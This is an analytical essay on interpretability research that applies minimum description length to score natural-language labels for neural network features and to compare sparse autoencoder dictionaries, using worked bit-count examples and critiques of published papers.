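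None of the three methods has been validated on features with a known number of concepts. Researchers could build such features by taking two latents that each respond to one specific word and defining a new feature whose activation on each token is the larger of the two. A good method should find two concepts in this feature and only one in each original latent, even when the word appears in texts about many different topics. Repeating the test with pairs of words increasingly similar in meaning would show when each method starts to count the two words as one concept.

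## Charging a label for its length and its errors

Researchers could avoid counting concepts by allowing labels of any length and penalizing each word. Adding "or Los Angeles" to a label would then be worthwhile only if it removed enough errors to outweigh the penalty for the extra words. The minimum description length (MDL) principle makes this comparison possible by measuring both words and errors in bits.

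### Two-part codes

Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978, as Grünwald and Roos recount in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019). MDL builds on the idea that any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. One string repeats "0001" 2,500 times, so a one-line program can print it. Another comes from coin tosses, and the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly be about as long as the string.

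Rissanen's original version uses a two-part code, which first describes a hypothesis $H$ and then describes the data $D$ with the help of $H$. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total

$$L(H) + L(D\mid H)$$

where $L$ is a length in bits.

To apply this to a feature, imagine two people who have the same 10,000 passages, but only one of them knows which passages make the feature fire. She sends the other a label ($H$), then any corrections ($D$) he needs to identify those passages exactly. A longer label may need fewer corrections, or none.

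An item with probability $P$ gets a code of about $-\log_2 P$ bits, so choosing one of $M$ equally likely items takes $\log_2 M$ bits. For a word from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 15.6 bits. At most two items can have one-bit codes and at most four can have two-bit codes, so not every label can have a short code.

### The cost of "or Los Angeles"

The numbers in this example are invented. The feature fires on 100 of the 10,000 passages because they mention Socrates, and on another 10 because they mention Los Angeles. For simplicity, "Los Angeles" counts as one word and "or" isn't counted.

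The label "Socrates" leaves 10 exceptions among the other 9,900 passages. Identifying them takes $\log_2\binom{9900}{10}$ bits, or about 111. Adding "or Los Angeles" takes about 16 bits and removes all 10 exceptions, so it saves about 95 bits overall. The table compares these two labels with some alternatives.

| Label | Bits for the label | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0 | 869 | 869 |
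| A list of the 110 passages | 869 | 0 | 869 |
| "Names" (true of 4,000 passages, including all 110) | 16 | 722 | 738 |
| "Socrates" | 16 | 111 | 127 |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 31 | 0 | 31 |

The totals leave out the bits needed to state the number of exceptions. With Grünwald's simple code for whole numbers, which takes $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits for the number $k$, including them would add less than 15 bits to any row and wouldn't change the order.

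A label that lists every passage is perfectly accurate, but it saves nothing because the list is as long as the corrections it replaces. The label "names" is short and covers both triggers, but it is little better than no label because the reader still has to find out which names matter. MDL therefore excludes both kinds of label, while an accuracy requirement alone could allow the first and a length limit alone could allow the second.

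Scoring a label by its length and its errors does not exclude lists of unrelated triggers. If a feature has fifty such triggers and each appears in 10 of the 10,000 passages, naming them all takes about 780 bits. Without a label, identifying the 500 passages that contain them takes about 2,858 bits. A label with fifty alternatives therefore scores very well, and a list of five frequent triggers passes just as easily.

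A long list may even take fewer bits than its items would separately. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024), which applies MDL to sets of if-then rules, subtracts $\log_2(K!)$ bits from the length of a set of $K$ rules because their order doesn't matter. The order of the alternatives in a label doesn't matter either, since "A or B" means the same as "B or A". With this correction, the fifty triggers take about 566 bits instead of 780, and the fiftieth adds only about 10.

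MDL favours a common theme when the vocabulary has a word for it. The formula for Neuron 106 in Mu and Andreas's vision network lists eight kinds of sports ground, which would take about 125 bits at the same number of bits per word. "Sports fields except football fields" is five words, or about 78 bits. If the two labels predict the neuron equally well, the shorter one has the lower total. But nothing shorter than "Socrates or Los Angeles" fits the feature in the example, so that list remains the best label.

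A criterion aimed at ad hoc explanations gives the same result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. They define an explanation $E$ as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ measures complexity. If $k$ is the label's length in bits, this is the MDL total with its sign reversed. Removing "or Los Angeles" makes the total 95 bits worse, and adding an irrelevant word makes it 16 bits worse. The list is therefore hard to vary, even though its two parts have nothing to do with each other.

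### More data allows longer labels

The feature might also fire on one passage about penguins. Identifying that one exception among about 9,900 passages takes 13 bits, while adding "or penguins" to the label takes 16, so the label should leave penguins out. If the sample grows to 100,000 passages and the number about penguins grows in proportion, there will be 10 such exceptions among about 99,000 passages. Identifying them would take about 144 bits, so the label should then include "or penguins".

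The feature hasn't changed. A trigger generally enters the label once it has appeared often enough, so a larger sample will justify a longer list for a feature with many rare triggers. Grünwald describes the same effect in curve fitting, where using MDL to fit polynomials to data from an exponential curve yields a more complex polynomial as the data increase. He describes the preference for simplicity as a strategy for small samples, not a belief that the world is simple. Likewise, the absence of penguins from the first label is not evidence that the feature doesn't respond to them.

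Researchers who compare the lengths of labels should therefore use the same amount of data for each. If a list keeps growing as data is added, its writer may have missed a common theme, although the feature could also have many triggers. For example, a list of sports grounds would grow as new sports appeared in the data, while "sports fields" would stay the same length.

In very large samples, even a one-off exception can be worth naming. The 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues recorded would make about 312,500 passages of 32 tokens. Identifying one passage takes 18 bits, so a 16-bit word that picks out only that passage would save between 2 and 3 bits. This is weak evidence for a real trigger, because the match could be a coincidence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, up to 50,000 passages could each have a unique word, so an exception in a random passage would have up to a one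 in six chance of being identifiable by a single word. A saving of 95 bits is far too large to be this kind of coincidence.

A similar calculation applies when a label predicts how strongly a feature activates. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a label with simulation score $r$ saves about $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$ bits per token compared with no label. Raising the score from 0.70 to 0.72 saves about 0.04 more bits per token, which would offset the length of two extra words on a test of 1,000 tokens and 26 on a test of 10,000. These figures are rough, since most features are inactive on nearly every token and the prediction errors are unlikely to be normal.

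### Coined words and the choice of code

Someone who wanted "Socrates or Los Angeles" to look simpler could add "socrangeles" to the vocabulary. The label would then take about 16 bits instead of 31, and the codes for the other words would barely get longer. But this only works for someone who has already seen what the feature does. Grünwald points out that once the data are known, one can always design a code that describes them in a single bit. The sender and receiver therefore have to agree on a code before the data are known.

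The sender and receiver could coin a word for every pair of words in the vocabulary, so that any feature with two triggers would have a one-word label. That would add about 1.25 billion words, and picking one of them would take about 30 bits. Listing the two triggers takes the same number of bits, once one bit is subtracted because their order doesn't matter, so the new words save nothing. Coining a word only for this feature saves nothing either if the sender has to include its definition in the message.

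This answers the objection about "socrangeles" but not the one about grandmothers, because English and Swedish had different vocabularies before anyone studied neural networks. Both languages are legitimate codes, and a language with "grue" as a basic colour word is too.

The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity may seem to solve this. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program in a given language that prints the data. The theorem states that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. For a very long string, the translator's length makes little difference.

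The length of a translator between two languages matters for feature labels because the labels are so short. The English and Swedish labels for grandmothers differ by one word and take only 16 or 31 bits, while a translator could take thousands. A guarantee that the labels' lengths differ by no more than thousands of bits is therefore useless. Grünwald makes the same point about small samples, where the chosen hypothesis can depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax.

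Grünwald reports that for many kinds of model, given enough data, two-part MDL finds the hypothesis that generated the data, if there is one, whatever code one starts with. So with enough passages, people using different vocabularies should agree on where a feature fires. But labels that are true of exactly the same passages always need the same corrections. If one community has the word "socrangeles" and another has only the list, no amount of data will make them agree on whether the label is one word or two.

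Later versions of MDL penalize the richness of a whole class of hypotheses instead of choosing a code for each one. This richness is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable hypotheses in the class. For labels, this would count synonyms only once. However, the class would still depend on the vocabulary, and people who study features usually want a particular label to read. Similarly, *Seqret* (2025), a method for finding rules in sequences of events, keeps the two-part code because its users are interested in the rules themselves.

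No general procedure can find the shortest program for every set of data, so researchers can't be sure they have found the shortest label. The total for any label is therefore only an upper limit, and someone may later find a shorter label, as Bricken and colleagues did for their base64 latent.

### Measuring the length of an English label

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that such measures can rank explanations differently, and they say it is an open question which one is right for interpretability. Parsimony brings back the difficulty of counting concepts, because it isn't always clear what counts as one entity.

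Counting words is the simplest way to measure conciseness, but then "that" counts as much as "bullring", and a writer could shorten a label just by making it less grammatical. Counting tokens gives many rare words more weight, because language models usually split them into several pieces. The result then depends on how a particular model splits words, which has little to do with how hard they are to understand.

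A label's improbability under a language model is a better measure in some respects. A label with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so "that" adds few bits where the model expects it. This measure can also distinguish between related and unrelated triggers. If the model gives "Plato" a probability of one in eight after "Socrates or", the word adds 3 bits. If it gives "Los Angeles" a probability of one in a million, that adds about 20. In the example with 10,000 passages, a single exception about Plato would justify adding "Plato" to the label, while "Los Angeles" would need at least two.

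This matches the intuition that some lists belong together better than a word count does. The effect is small, though, because the 10 passages about Los Angeles save 111 bits, far more than the 20 bits needed to name it. The probabilities also reflect which words people use together, whether or not they form a concept. "Fish or chips" could take few bits because the pair is familiar from menus. A feature for a concept that few people write about would need many bits to label, even if the concept were perfectly coherent.

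### Rewarding improbable labels

One labelling method uses the probability of a label in the opposite way. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, were concerned that people often give accurate but generic labels to neurons in vision models. For example, an annotator described one neuron as detecting "text" when it responded specifically to text on screens. Their method, MILAN, looks for the description $d$ that maximises

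$$\log p(d\mid E) - \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of image regions that activate the neuron most. The first term is high if people would use the description for these regions, and the second lowers the score of descriptions that people would use for any neuron. "Text on screens" therefore benefits from being less common than "text".

MDL can also favour "text on screens", but for a different reason. The extra words lengthen the label, so they reduce the total description length only if they rule out enough images of other text on which the neuron doesn't fire.

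The two methods turn out to be closely related. Bayes' rule allows one to rewrite MILAN's score, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second term, as

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d) \;=\; \log p(E\mid d) + (1-\lambda)\log p(d) - \log p(E)$$

The last term is the same for every description. When $\lambda$ is 0, the other terms are an MDL total with its sign reversed, which includes the full penalty for an improbable description. When $\lambda$ is 1, as in the original formula, that penalty disappears and only the fit matters.

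Hernandez and colleagues found that the original formula tended to produce awkward English because it penalized common words such as "the". They set $\lambda$ to 0.2 in all their experiments, which keeps 80% of the charge. In practice, MILAN is therefore closer to MDL than its original formula suggests. The comparison is only approximate, since they trained separate models for $p(d\mid E)$ and $p(d)$, whose estimates need not satisfy Bayes' rule exactly.

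They compared this setting with $\lambda = 0$ by measuring how similar the descriptions were to human ones. The scores rose on all four networks, by 0.01 to 0.08 (from 0.27 to 0.35 on one of them). A slightly reduced charge therefore seems to give more human-like labels, at least for these neurons, but this doesn't show that the labels predict the neurons better.

MILAN also missed half of a disjunctive label when it described a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes but left out the cupcakes. The objective doesn't obviously favour this omission, because "dog faces" is a poor fit for regions that show cupcakes. The training data may be responsible, since Hernandez and colleagues asked annotators to describe what a set of image regions had in common, which may have trained the model to describe a single theme.

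### Labels that leave the errors to the reader

All these calculations assume that a label makes a definite prediction about every passage, but many English labels don't. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that more than 30% of the labels GPT-4 wrote for Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". One label is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks.

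Such ambiguities can outweigh any difference in length. If a neuron fires on 1,000 periods in a text that also has 100 question and exclamation marks, a reader who takes the label to mean only periods needs no corrections, while one who takes it to mean all sentence-ending punctuation needs about 479 bits to find the 100 errors. The label "periods" would be shorter and clearer.

Phrases like "related to" also avoid the length penalty for a full list. "Pizza and related food items" is only a few words long, however many foods the neuron responds to, because readers have to work out the other foods themselves. Researchers could make the corrections well defined by using one scorer's reading of every label, but the total would then depend on that scorer's knowledge and how broadly it interprets "related".

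Existing scores can also fail to penalise a label for including an alternative that doesn't activate the feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The ten passages in the simulation test would rarely expose the mistake, as with EleutherAI's label "the word stop". MDL does penalise the extra year. If each year appears in 20 of 10,000 passages, including "2001" takes 16 bits for the word and 37 more to correct its 20 false positives.

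The paper's own test checked 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8 for both kinds of error. On average, the neuron fired on only 64% of the examples that fitted its label, and the label covered only 50% of the examples on which the neuron fired. Among these labels, the simulation score was almost unrelated to accuracy on the new test (a correlation of −0.1). An MDL total based on the original ten passages would have missed many of the same errors, so test passages still need to be chosen well even when labels are penalized for length.

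The paper suggests that labels might be better written in a programming language than in English. A program makes a definite prediction for every input, and its length is easy to measure. But a program that recognises references to Shanghai would either be very long or have to call a language model, and someone would then have to decide whether to count the model's length too. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) avoids this problem by applying MDL to the numerical codes of an SAE without putting its latents into words.

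## Compressing activations with sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde and colleagues use "explanation" to mean the numbers that an SAE produces for an activation, together with the decoder that turns those numbers back into an approximation of the activation. They note that someone would still have to interpret the latents to put the explanation into English, and they leave that step out. The length they minimise is therefore the number of bits needed to send a model's activations, regardless of how long the latents' labels are.

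They still hope that description length can make SAE evaluations less dependent on human ratings. This would work if dictionaries that compress activations well also tended to have latents that people can understand.

### The cost of sending an activation

Suppose that a sender wants to transmit a model's activations on many tokens, and that the receiver will accept a certain amount of error. The sender first sends the decoder, which the receiver needs only once. She then sends the latents' activations $\mathbf{z}$ for each token. The total is

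$$\text{DL} = |\mathbf{z}|_{\text{bits}} + |\text{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}$$

With enough tokens, the first term dominates, so Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore the second in their calculations. They choose the SAE with the shortest description among those whose error is small enough.

For a single token, the sender has to identify each active latent and state its value. Picking one latent out of a dictionary of $D$ takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and the value takes $B$ bits. If $L_0$ latents are active on average, then

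$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

This is an upper bound because common latents could have shorter codes and the order in which the sender lists the active latents carries no information.

An SAE with a lower $L_0$ has fewer latents to send, but it usually needs a larger dictionary to reach the same accuracy, and each latent then takes more bits to identify. Rewarding sparsity alone doesn't account for these extra bits. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate entry for every activation, so $L_0$ is 1 and each latent stands for one exact text.

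Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the bound with GPT-2, allowing 7 bits per value. Their example SAE has 65 active latents per token out of 25,000. The dense alternative sends the model's 768 raw values. The one-hot alternative has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257.

| Method | Calculation from the bound | Bits per token | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
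| SAE | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Dense | 768 × 7 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One-hot | 1 × (7 + 128 × 15.6) | 2,006 | 13,993 |

The published figure for the one-hot code, 13,993, is the product of the 7 bits for the value and the 1,999 bits for the index, but the bound adds them. A reader asked about this figure in a comment on the forum version by Ayonrinde and colleagues. One of the researchers confirmed the multiplication and added that 1,999 bits would still be more than the SAE needs. The updated paper repeats the figure. With the correction, the SAE still has the shortest code, but the one-hot code is now much shorter than the dense one.

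The comparison is also uneven, as the researchers acknowledge, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods are supposed to lose nothing. An ideal code for the raw values that lost the same 7% would need at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1/0.07)$, or about 1.9 bits per value, which comes to about 1,470 bits per token. Nearly all of the SAE's advantage over the dense code therefore comes from allowing it to lose information. Ignoring the order of 65 latents could also cut the SAE's figure by about 300 bits.

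The bound also leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, and this matters. Suppose the one-hot dictionary only had entries for the activations in a dataset of 10 million tokens. The bound would then give about 30 bits per token, far fewer than for the SAE. But the sender would also have to send 10 million entries of 5,376 bits each, which adds 5,376 bits per token because each entry is used only once. The SAE's decoder takes about 134 million bits at the same precision, which adds only 13 bits per token. A dictionary that memorises the data is therefore a bad explanation for the same reason as a label that lists every passage, but the bound alone doesn't show this.

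### Strokes as the shortest description of digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. To compare the SAEs at equal error, they varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents, and kept settings that gave a mean squared error of about 0.015. Rounding the active values to roughly 5 bits barely changed this error. They then added up the entropies of the individual latents. A latent's entropy is the average number of bits per image needed to record its value, using a code matched to how often each value occurs.

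The narrowest dictionaries had many active latents, which looked like small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns over the whole image. The widest dictionaries had few active latents, which looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like longer line segments or pen strokes that could each appear in several digits.

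Strokes seem to describe handwriting better than fragments or memorised digits do. But the researchers judged this by looking at a sample of the latents, without writing labels or asking raters. The SAEs also worked on image pixels, not on the activations of another network, so the experiment can't show that the same thing happens in a language model.

The result also shows how a short code can complicate labels. Someone who only had names for digits might label a latent for one stroke "a 4, 7 or 9" and a latent that resembles a whole digit "a 7". As with the neuron for vertical rails, the stroke has a short label only for people who think to name strokes.

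### When splitting a latent saves bits

SAEs with larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits are useful. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention a latent for mathematical terminology that split into separate latents for topics such as quantifiers and category theory. Other splits add little. Bricken and colleagues found dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

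A small model shows when splitting shortens the code. Suppose that two properties, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE could have one latent for each property and activate both when the properties occur together. It could also have three latents that never fire together, for "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. If each latent is either on or off, a latent that is on with probability $p$ costs

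$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input.

| | $L_0$ with two latents | $L_0$ with three | Bits with two latents | Bits with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (together on 1% of inputs) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| A and B together on 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The three latents always have the lower $L_0$, so choosing by sparsity alone would split the properties in both cases. Choosing by description length would split them only if they occur together often enough, which in this example means on at least about 2.5% of inputs.

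This seems sensible. If A is the word "New" and B is the word "York", a separate latent for "New York" is useful because the combination is so common. But the three latents don't have simpler labels. One would have to be labeled "York, except in New York", and feature absorption also produces this kind of exception. The saving depends on how often the latents fire, regardless of their labels.

The preference also depends on giving each latent its own code. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four possibilities (A alone, B alone, both, neither), so a single code for the whole combination would be the same length with either dictionary, 0.938 bits in the independent case and 0.680 in the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the bits for each latent separately because they place a further requirement on explanations.

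### Latents that people can understand separately

They call this requirement independent additivity. An explanation $e$ is independently additive if the explanation of several latents together is approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

$$e\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{z}_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(\mathbf{z}_i)$$

The meaning of "sum" depends on the kind of explanation. Summing adjectives means putting the words together, so "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" give "the big blue bouncy ball". Summing activations means adding vectors.

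The argument for the requirement is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could study how each pair interacts. If the latents are additive, a researcher can learn about them one at a time, and can change one latent's activation and predict the effect without checking the rest.

Compression alone does not meet the requirement that each part of a code be interpretable on its own. If the first digit of a code means "Socrates" when the second digit is 0 and "Los Angeles" when it is 1, nobody can interpret the first digit without the second, however short the code is. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude nonlinear decoders because they can use dependencies like this to compress activations further. A standard SAE satisfies the requirement because its decoder adds up the directions of the active latents.

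They do allow latents to form a tree, in which one latent can fire only if its parent does. A standard SAE might have one latent for birds and another for "animals except birds". A tree would have a latent for all animals and, below it, a latent for birds, whose state the sender transmits only when the animal latent is on. If 10% of inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds, the average code length falls slightly, from 0.573 bits to 0.569, while $L_0$ rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The shorter code also has simpler labels, because "animals except birds" becomes "animals".

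Even if the latents' vectors add, a reader may not be able to add up their labels. Latents labeled "fake" and "diamond" could have directions that add, but a fake diamond isn't both fake and a diamond. More importantly, the requirement concerns how latents combine, so it doesn't limit how many unrelated things can activate a single latent.

### Short codes whose latents need lists

Suppose a model represents every person with the direction $\mathbf{p}$ and every place with $\mathbf{q}$, and adds a third direction $\mathbf{u}$ only for Socrates and Los Angeles. Later layers can still distinguish the two, because $\mathbf{u}$ appears with $\mathbf{p}$ for Socrates and with $\mathbf{q}$ for Los Angeles. An SAE with a latent for each of the three directions reconstructs these activations perfectly, and its latent for $\mathbf{u}$ has to be labeled "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles".

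The SAE could instead have two latents with the direction $\mathbf{u}$, one that fires only on Socrates and one that fires only on Los Angeles. Each label would name one thing, and the reconstruction and the average number of active latents would stay the same. But if each trigger appears on 1% of inputs, encoding the two latents takes 0.162 bits per input, while encoding the shared latent takes 0.141. Under this code, sharing always takes fewer bits when the triggers never occur together, and the dictionary needs one fewer entry. Choosing between the two dictionaries by sparsity would therefore favor neither, while choosing by description length favors the one with the disjunctive label.

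The effect can be much larger. For example, four neurons that are each on or off can represent sixteen equally common topics, with a different pattern for each topic. One possible dictionary has a latent for each neuron. Each latent is on half the time and takes 1 bit to encode, for a total of 4 bits, but it fires on eight unrelated topics. Another dictionary has a latent for each topic except the one where all the neurons are off. Each of these fifteen latents can be labeled perfectly with one topic, and together they take 5.06 bits. Sparsity favors this more interpretable dictionary, which has an average of 0.94 active latents, compared with 2 in the first.

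Independent additivity doesn't rule out the four latents, since their decoder is linear. Their labels also combine simply, because the current topic is the only one that appears in every active latent's list and in no inactive latent's list.

Adding the length of the labels to the description length would do little to fix this. It makes no difference for Socrates and Los Angeles, because one label naming both takes as many bits as two labels naming one each. For the sixteen topics, at 15.6 bits per name, four lists of eight topics take about 500 bits, while fifteen single names take about 234. But the sender sends the labels only once, so the dictionary with the lists, which has the shorter code, makes up the difference after about 250 inputs.

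### Concepts that occur together

Both examples assume that the model reuses directions for unrelated concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study a toy model in which every concept has its own direction, at right angles to the others. The best code in this model can still be polysemantic, but for a different reason.

They measure the complexity of a code by $L_0$ alone. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the total activation of the latents instead. Neither measure includes a penalty for a larger dictionary, so these are not tests of description length in bits.

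In the toy model, a monosemantic latent reduces the error by one unit each time it correctly fires. If inputs contain three concepts on average and two monosemantic latents are active, one unit of error remains. A latent that represents two concepts can remove two units when both are present, but still counts as one active latent. Suppose only one latent is available for concepts A and B. The inequality that Mencattini and colleagues derive implies that a combined latent has a lower error than a latent for B alone if A is present in more than half of the inputs that contain B.

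Socrates and Los Angeles don't meet this condition because they never occur together, so the toy model gives no reason to merge them. Salt and pepper might meet it. A latent that combined them would probably also fire, more weakly, when only one is present, so its label would have to mention both. In a small simulation with four concepts and three latents, the latents started nearly monosemantic and became mixed as training reduced the error.

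Mencattini and colleagues also prove that requiring monosemantic latents can never improve the best possible combination of sparsity and error, because the requirement only removes options. Lowering the maximum formula length can't raise the best attainable IoU for the same reason. More informatively, they show that how much the requirement worsens sparsity or error depends on which concepts occur together in the data. They conclude that changes to the SAE alone can't remove polysemanticity without raising the error or $L_0$, although they caution that their toy assumptions don't hold exactly in real SAEs.

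### Blocks of directions

A shorter code can also come with simpler labels. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced the single directions in an SAE with blocks of several directions that become active together. They compared description lengths on DINOv3, a vision model. Their accounting is more complete than the bound for GPT-2, and includes the identity of the active blocks, the values within them, the remaining error, and the dictionary's length divided by the number of tokens it serves. Counting the remaining error lets them compare methods that reconstruct the activations more or less accurately. They set the permitted error by checking how much they could degrade the activations before the model did worse at tasks such as classification.

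Identifying blocks takes fewer bits than identifying separate directions. For example, choosing 32 directions from 32,768 takes about 362 bits. If the 32,768 directions form 8,192 blocks of four, choosing 8 blocks takes about 89 bits. In the experiments, blocks gave shorter descriptions than ordinary SAEs for every dictionary size and level of sparsity, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 directions per block, an average block effectively used only about three.

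They studied InceptionV1, an older vision model with neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. An SAE likewise produces many latents that each cover a narrow range of angles, but a single block covered all orientations, and the position within the block indicated the angle. Someone labelling the block could write "curves" instead of labelling each range separately.

Another block, from DINOv3, responds to both cabbages and cauliflowers. The researchers generated images for points along a path through the block, and these change smoothly from leaves to florets. The label "cabbage or cauliflower" is disjunctive, but the points in between also mean something, as Gärdenfors would require of a natural property. Still, a block doesn't have to be this coherent to reduce the description length, because grouping any directions that are often active together could save bits.

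### Evidence from language models

Mencattini and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about labels. They compared published SAEs for the language model Gemma on several measures, including one based on automatic labels. Among SAEs of one common type, they examined pairs where one SAE was at least as good as the other on both sparsity and error, and better on at least one. In 89% of these pairs, the better SAE also had the better label score.

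Mencattini and colleagues take this result as a sign that label scores fail to measure polysemanticity, because their theory predicts that monosemantic latents involve a tradeoff. On its face, the result instead supports the idea that efficient codes have understandable latents.

This inference seems too strong. The theory concerns the least polysemantic SAE possible for a given sparsity and error, but researchers didn't train these SAEs to be as monosemantic as possible. A poorly trained SAE could be worse in every respect without contradicting the theory. The result doesn't clearly support compression either, because some of the better SAEs may have had larger dictionaries, which would increase their description length.

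Zhang and Wang found a possible drawback of sparsity. In 17 of the 18 combinations of dictionary size and SAE type they examined for GPT-2 Small, SAEs with a lower $L_0$ had latents with higher dominance, meaning that individual latents accounted for more of the total activation. They ask whether the pressure for sparsity separates concepts or mostly suppresses minor latents and concentrates activity in a few large ones. Description length also favors a low $L_0$, so it could have the same effect, although the penalty for a larger dictionary might strengthen or weaken that effect.

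Zhang and Wang also argue that earlier proposals for what makes a good dictionary, including the one by Ayonrinde and colleagues, typically choose their criteria without first saying what the latents are for. Their criticism applies here because a code that is good for sending activations need not be good for explaining them to people. To test this directly, one could train several SAEs on one language model to the same error, rank them by description length, and check how many of each one's latents have accurate labels that name one concept. Ayonrinde and colleagues only did the arithmetic for GPT-2, and Fel and colleagues measured description length on a vision model.

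### Conciseness among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi later gave description length a more modest role, treating conciseness as one of several virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true, along with others such as accuracy and success on new data. They also list simplicity among the virtues that current interpretability methods often neglect.

Their definition measures the length of an explanation relative to a background theory, which is what the receiver already knows. It can therefore apply to both the code for an activation and the label for a latent. For the code, the background could include the SAE's decoder, and the length is the number of bits per token. For the label, the background includes English, and the length is that of a phrase. An SAE can encode activations concisely even when many of its latents have long labels.

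Another of their virtues, unification, sounds closer to what separates a concept from a list. They describe it as an explanation's ability to connect disparate observations. Formally, it compares the probability that an explanation gives to all the observations together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one:

$$\text{Unif}(E) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}\right]$$

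A label such as "sports fields" makes a separate prediction about each input, so the fraction's numerator and denominator are equal and the score is zero. "Mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" scores zero for the same reason. An explanation that predicts which inputs will behave alike could score higher, but the formula can't distinguish a list from a theme when both already predict every input separately.
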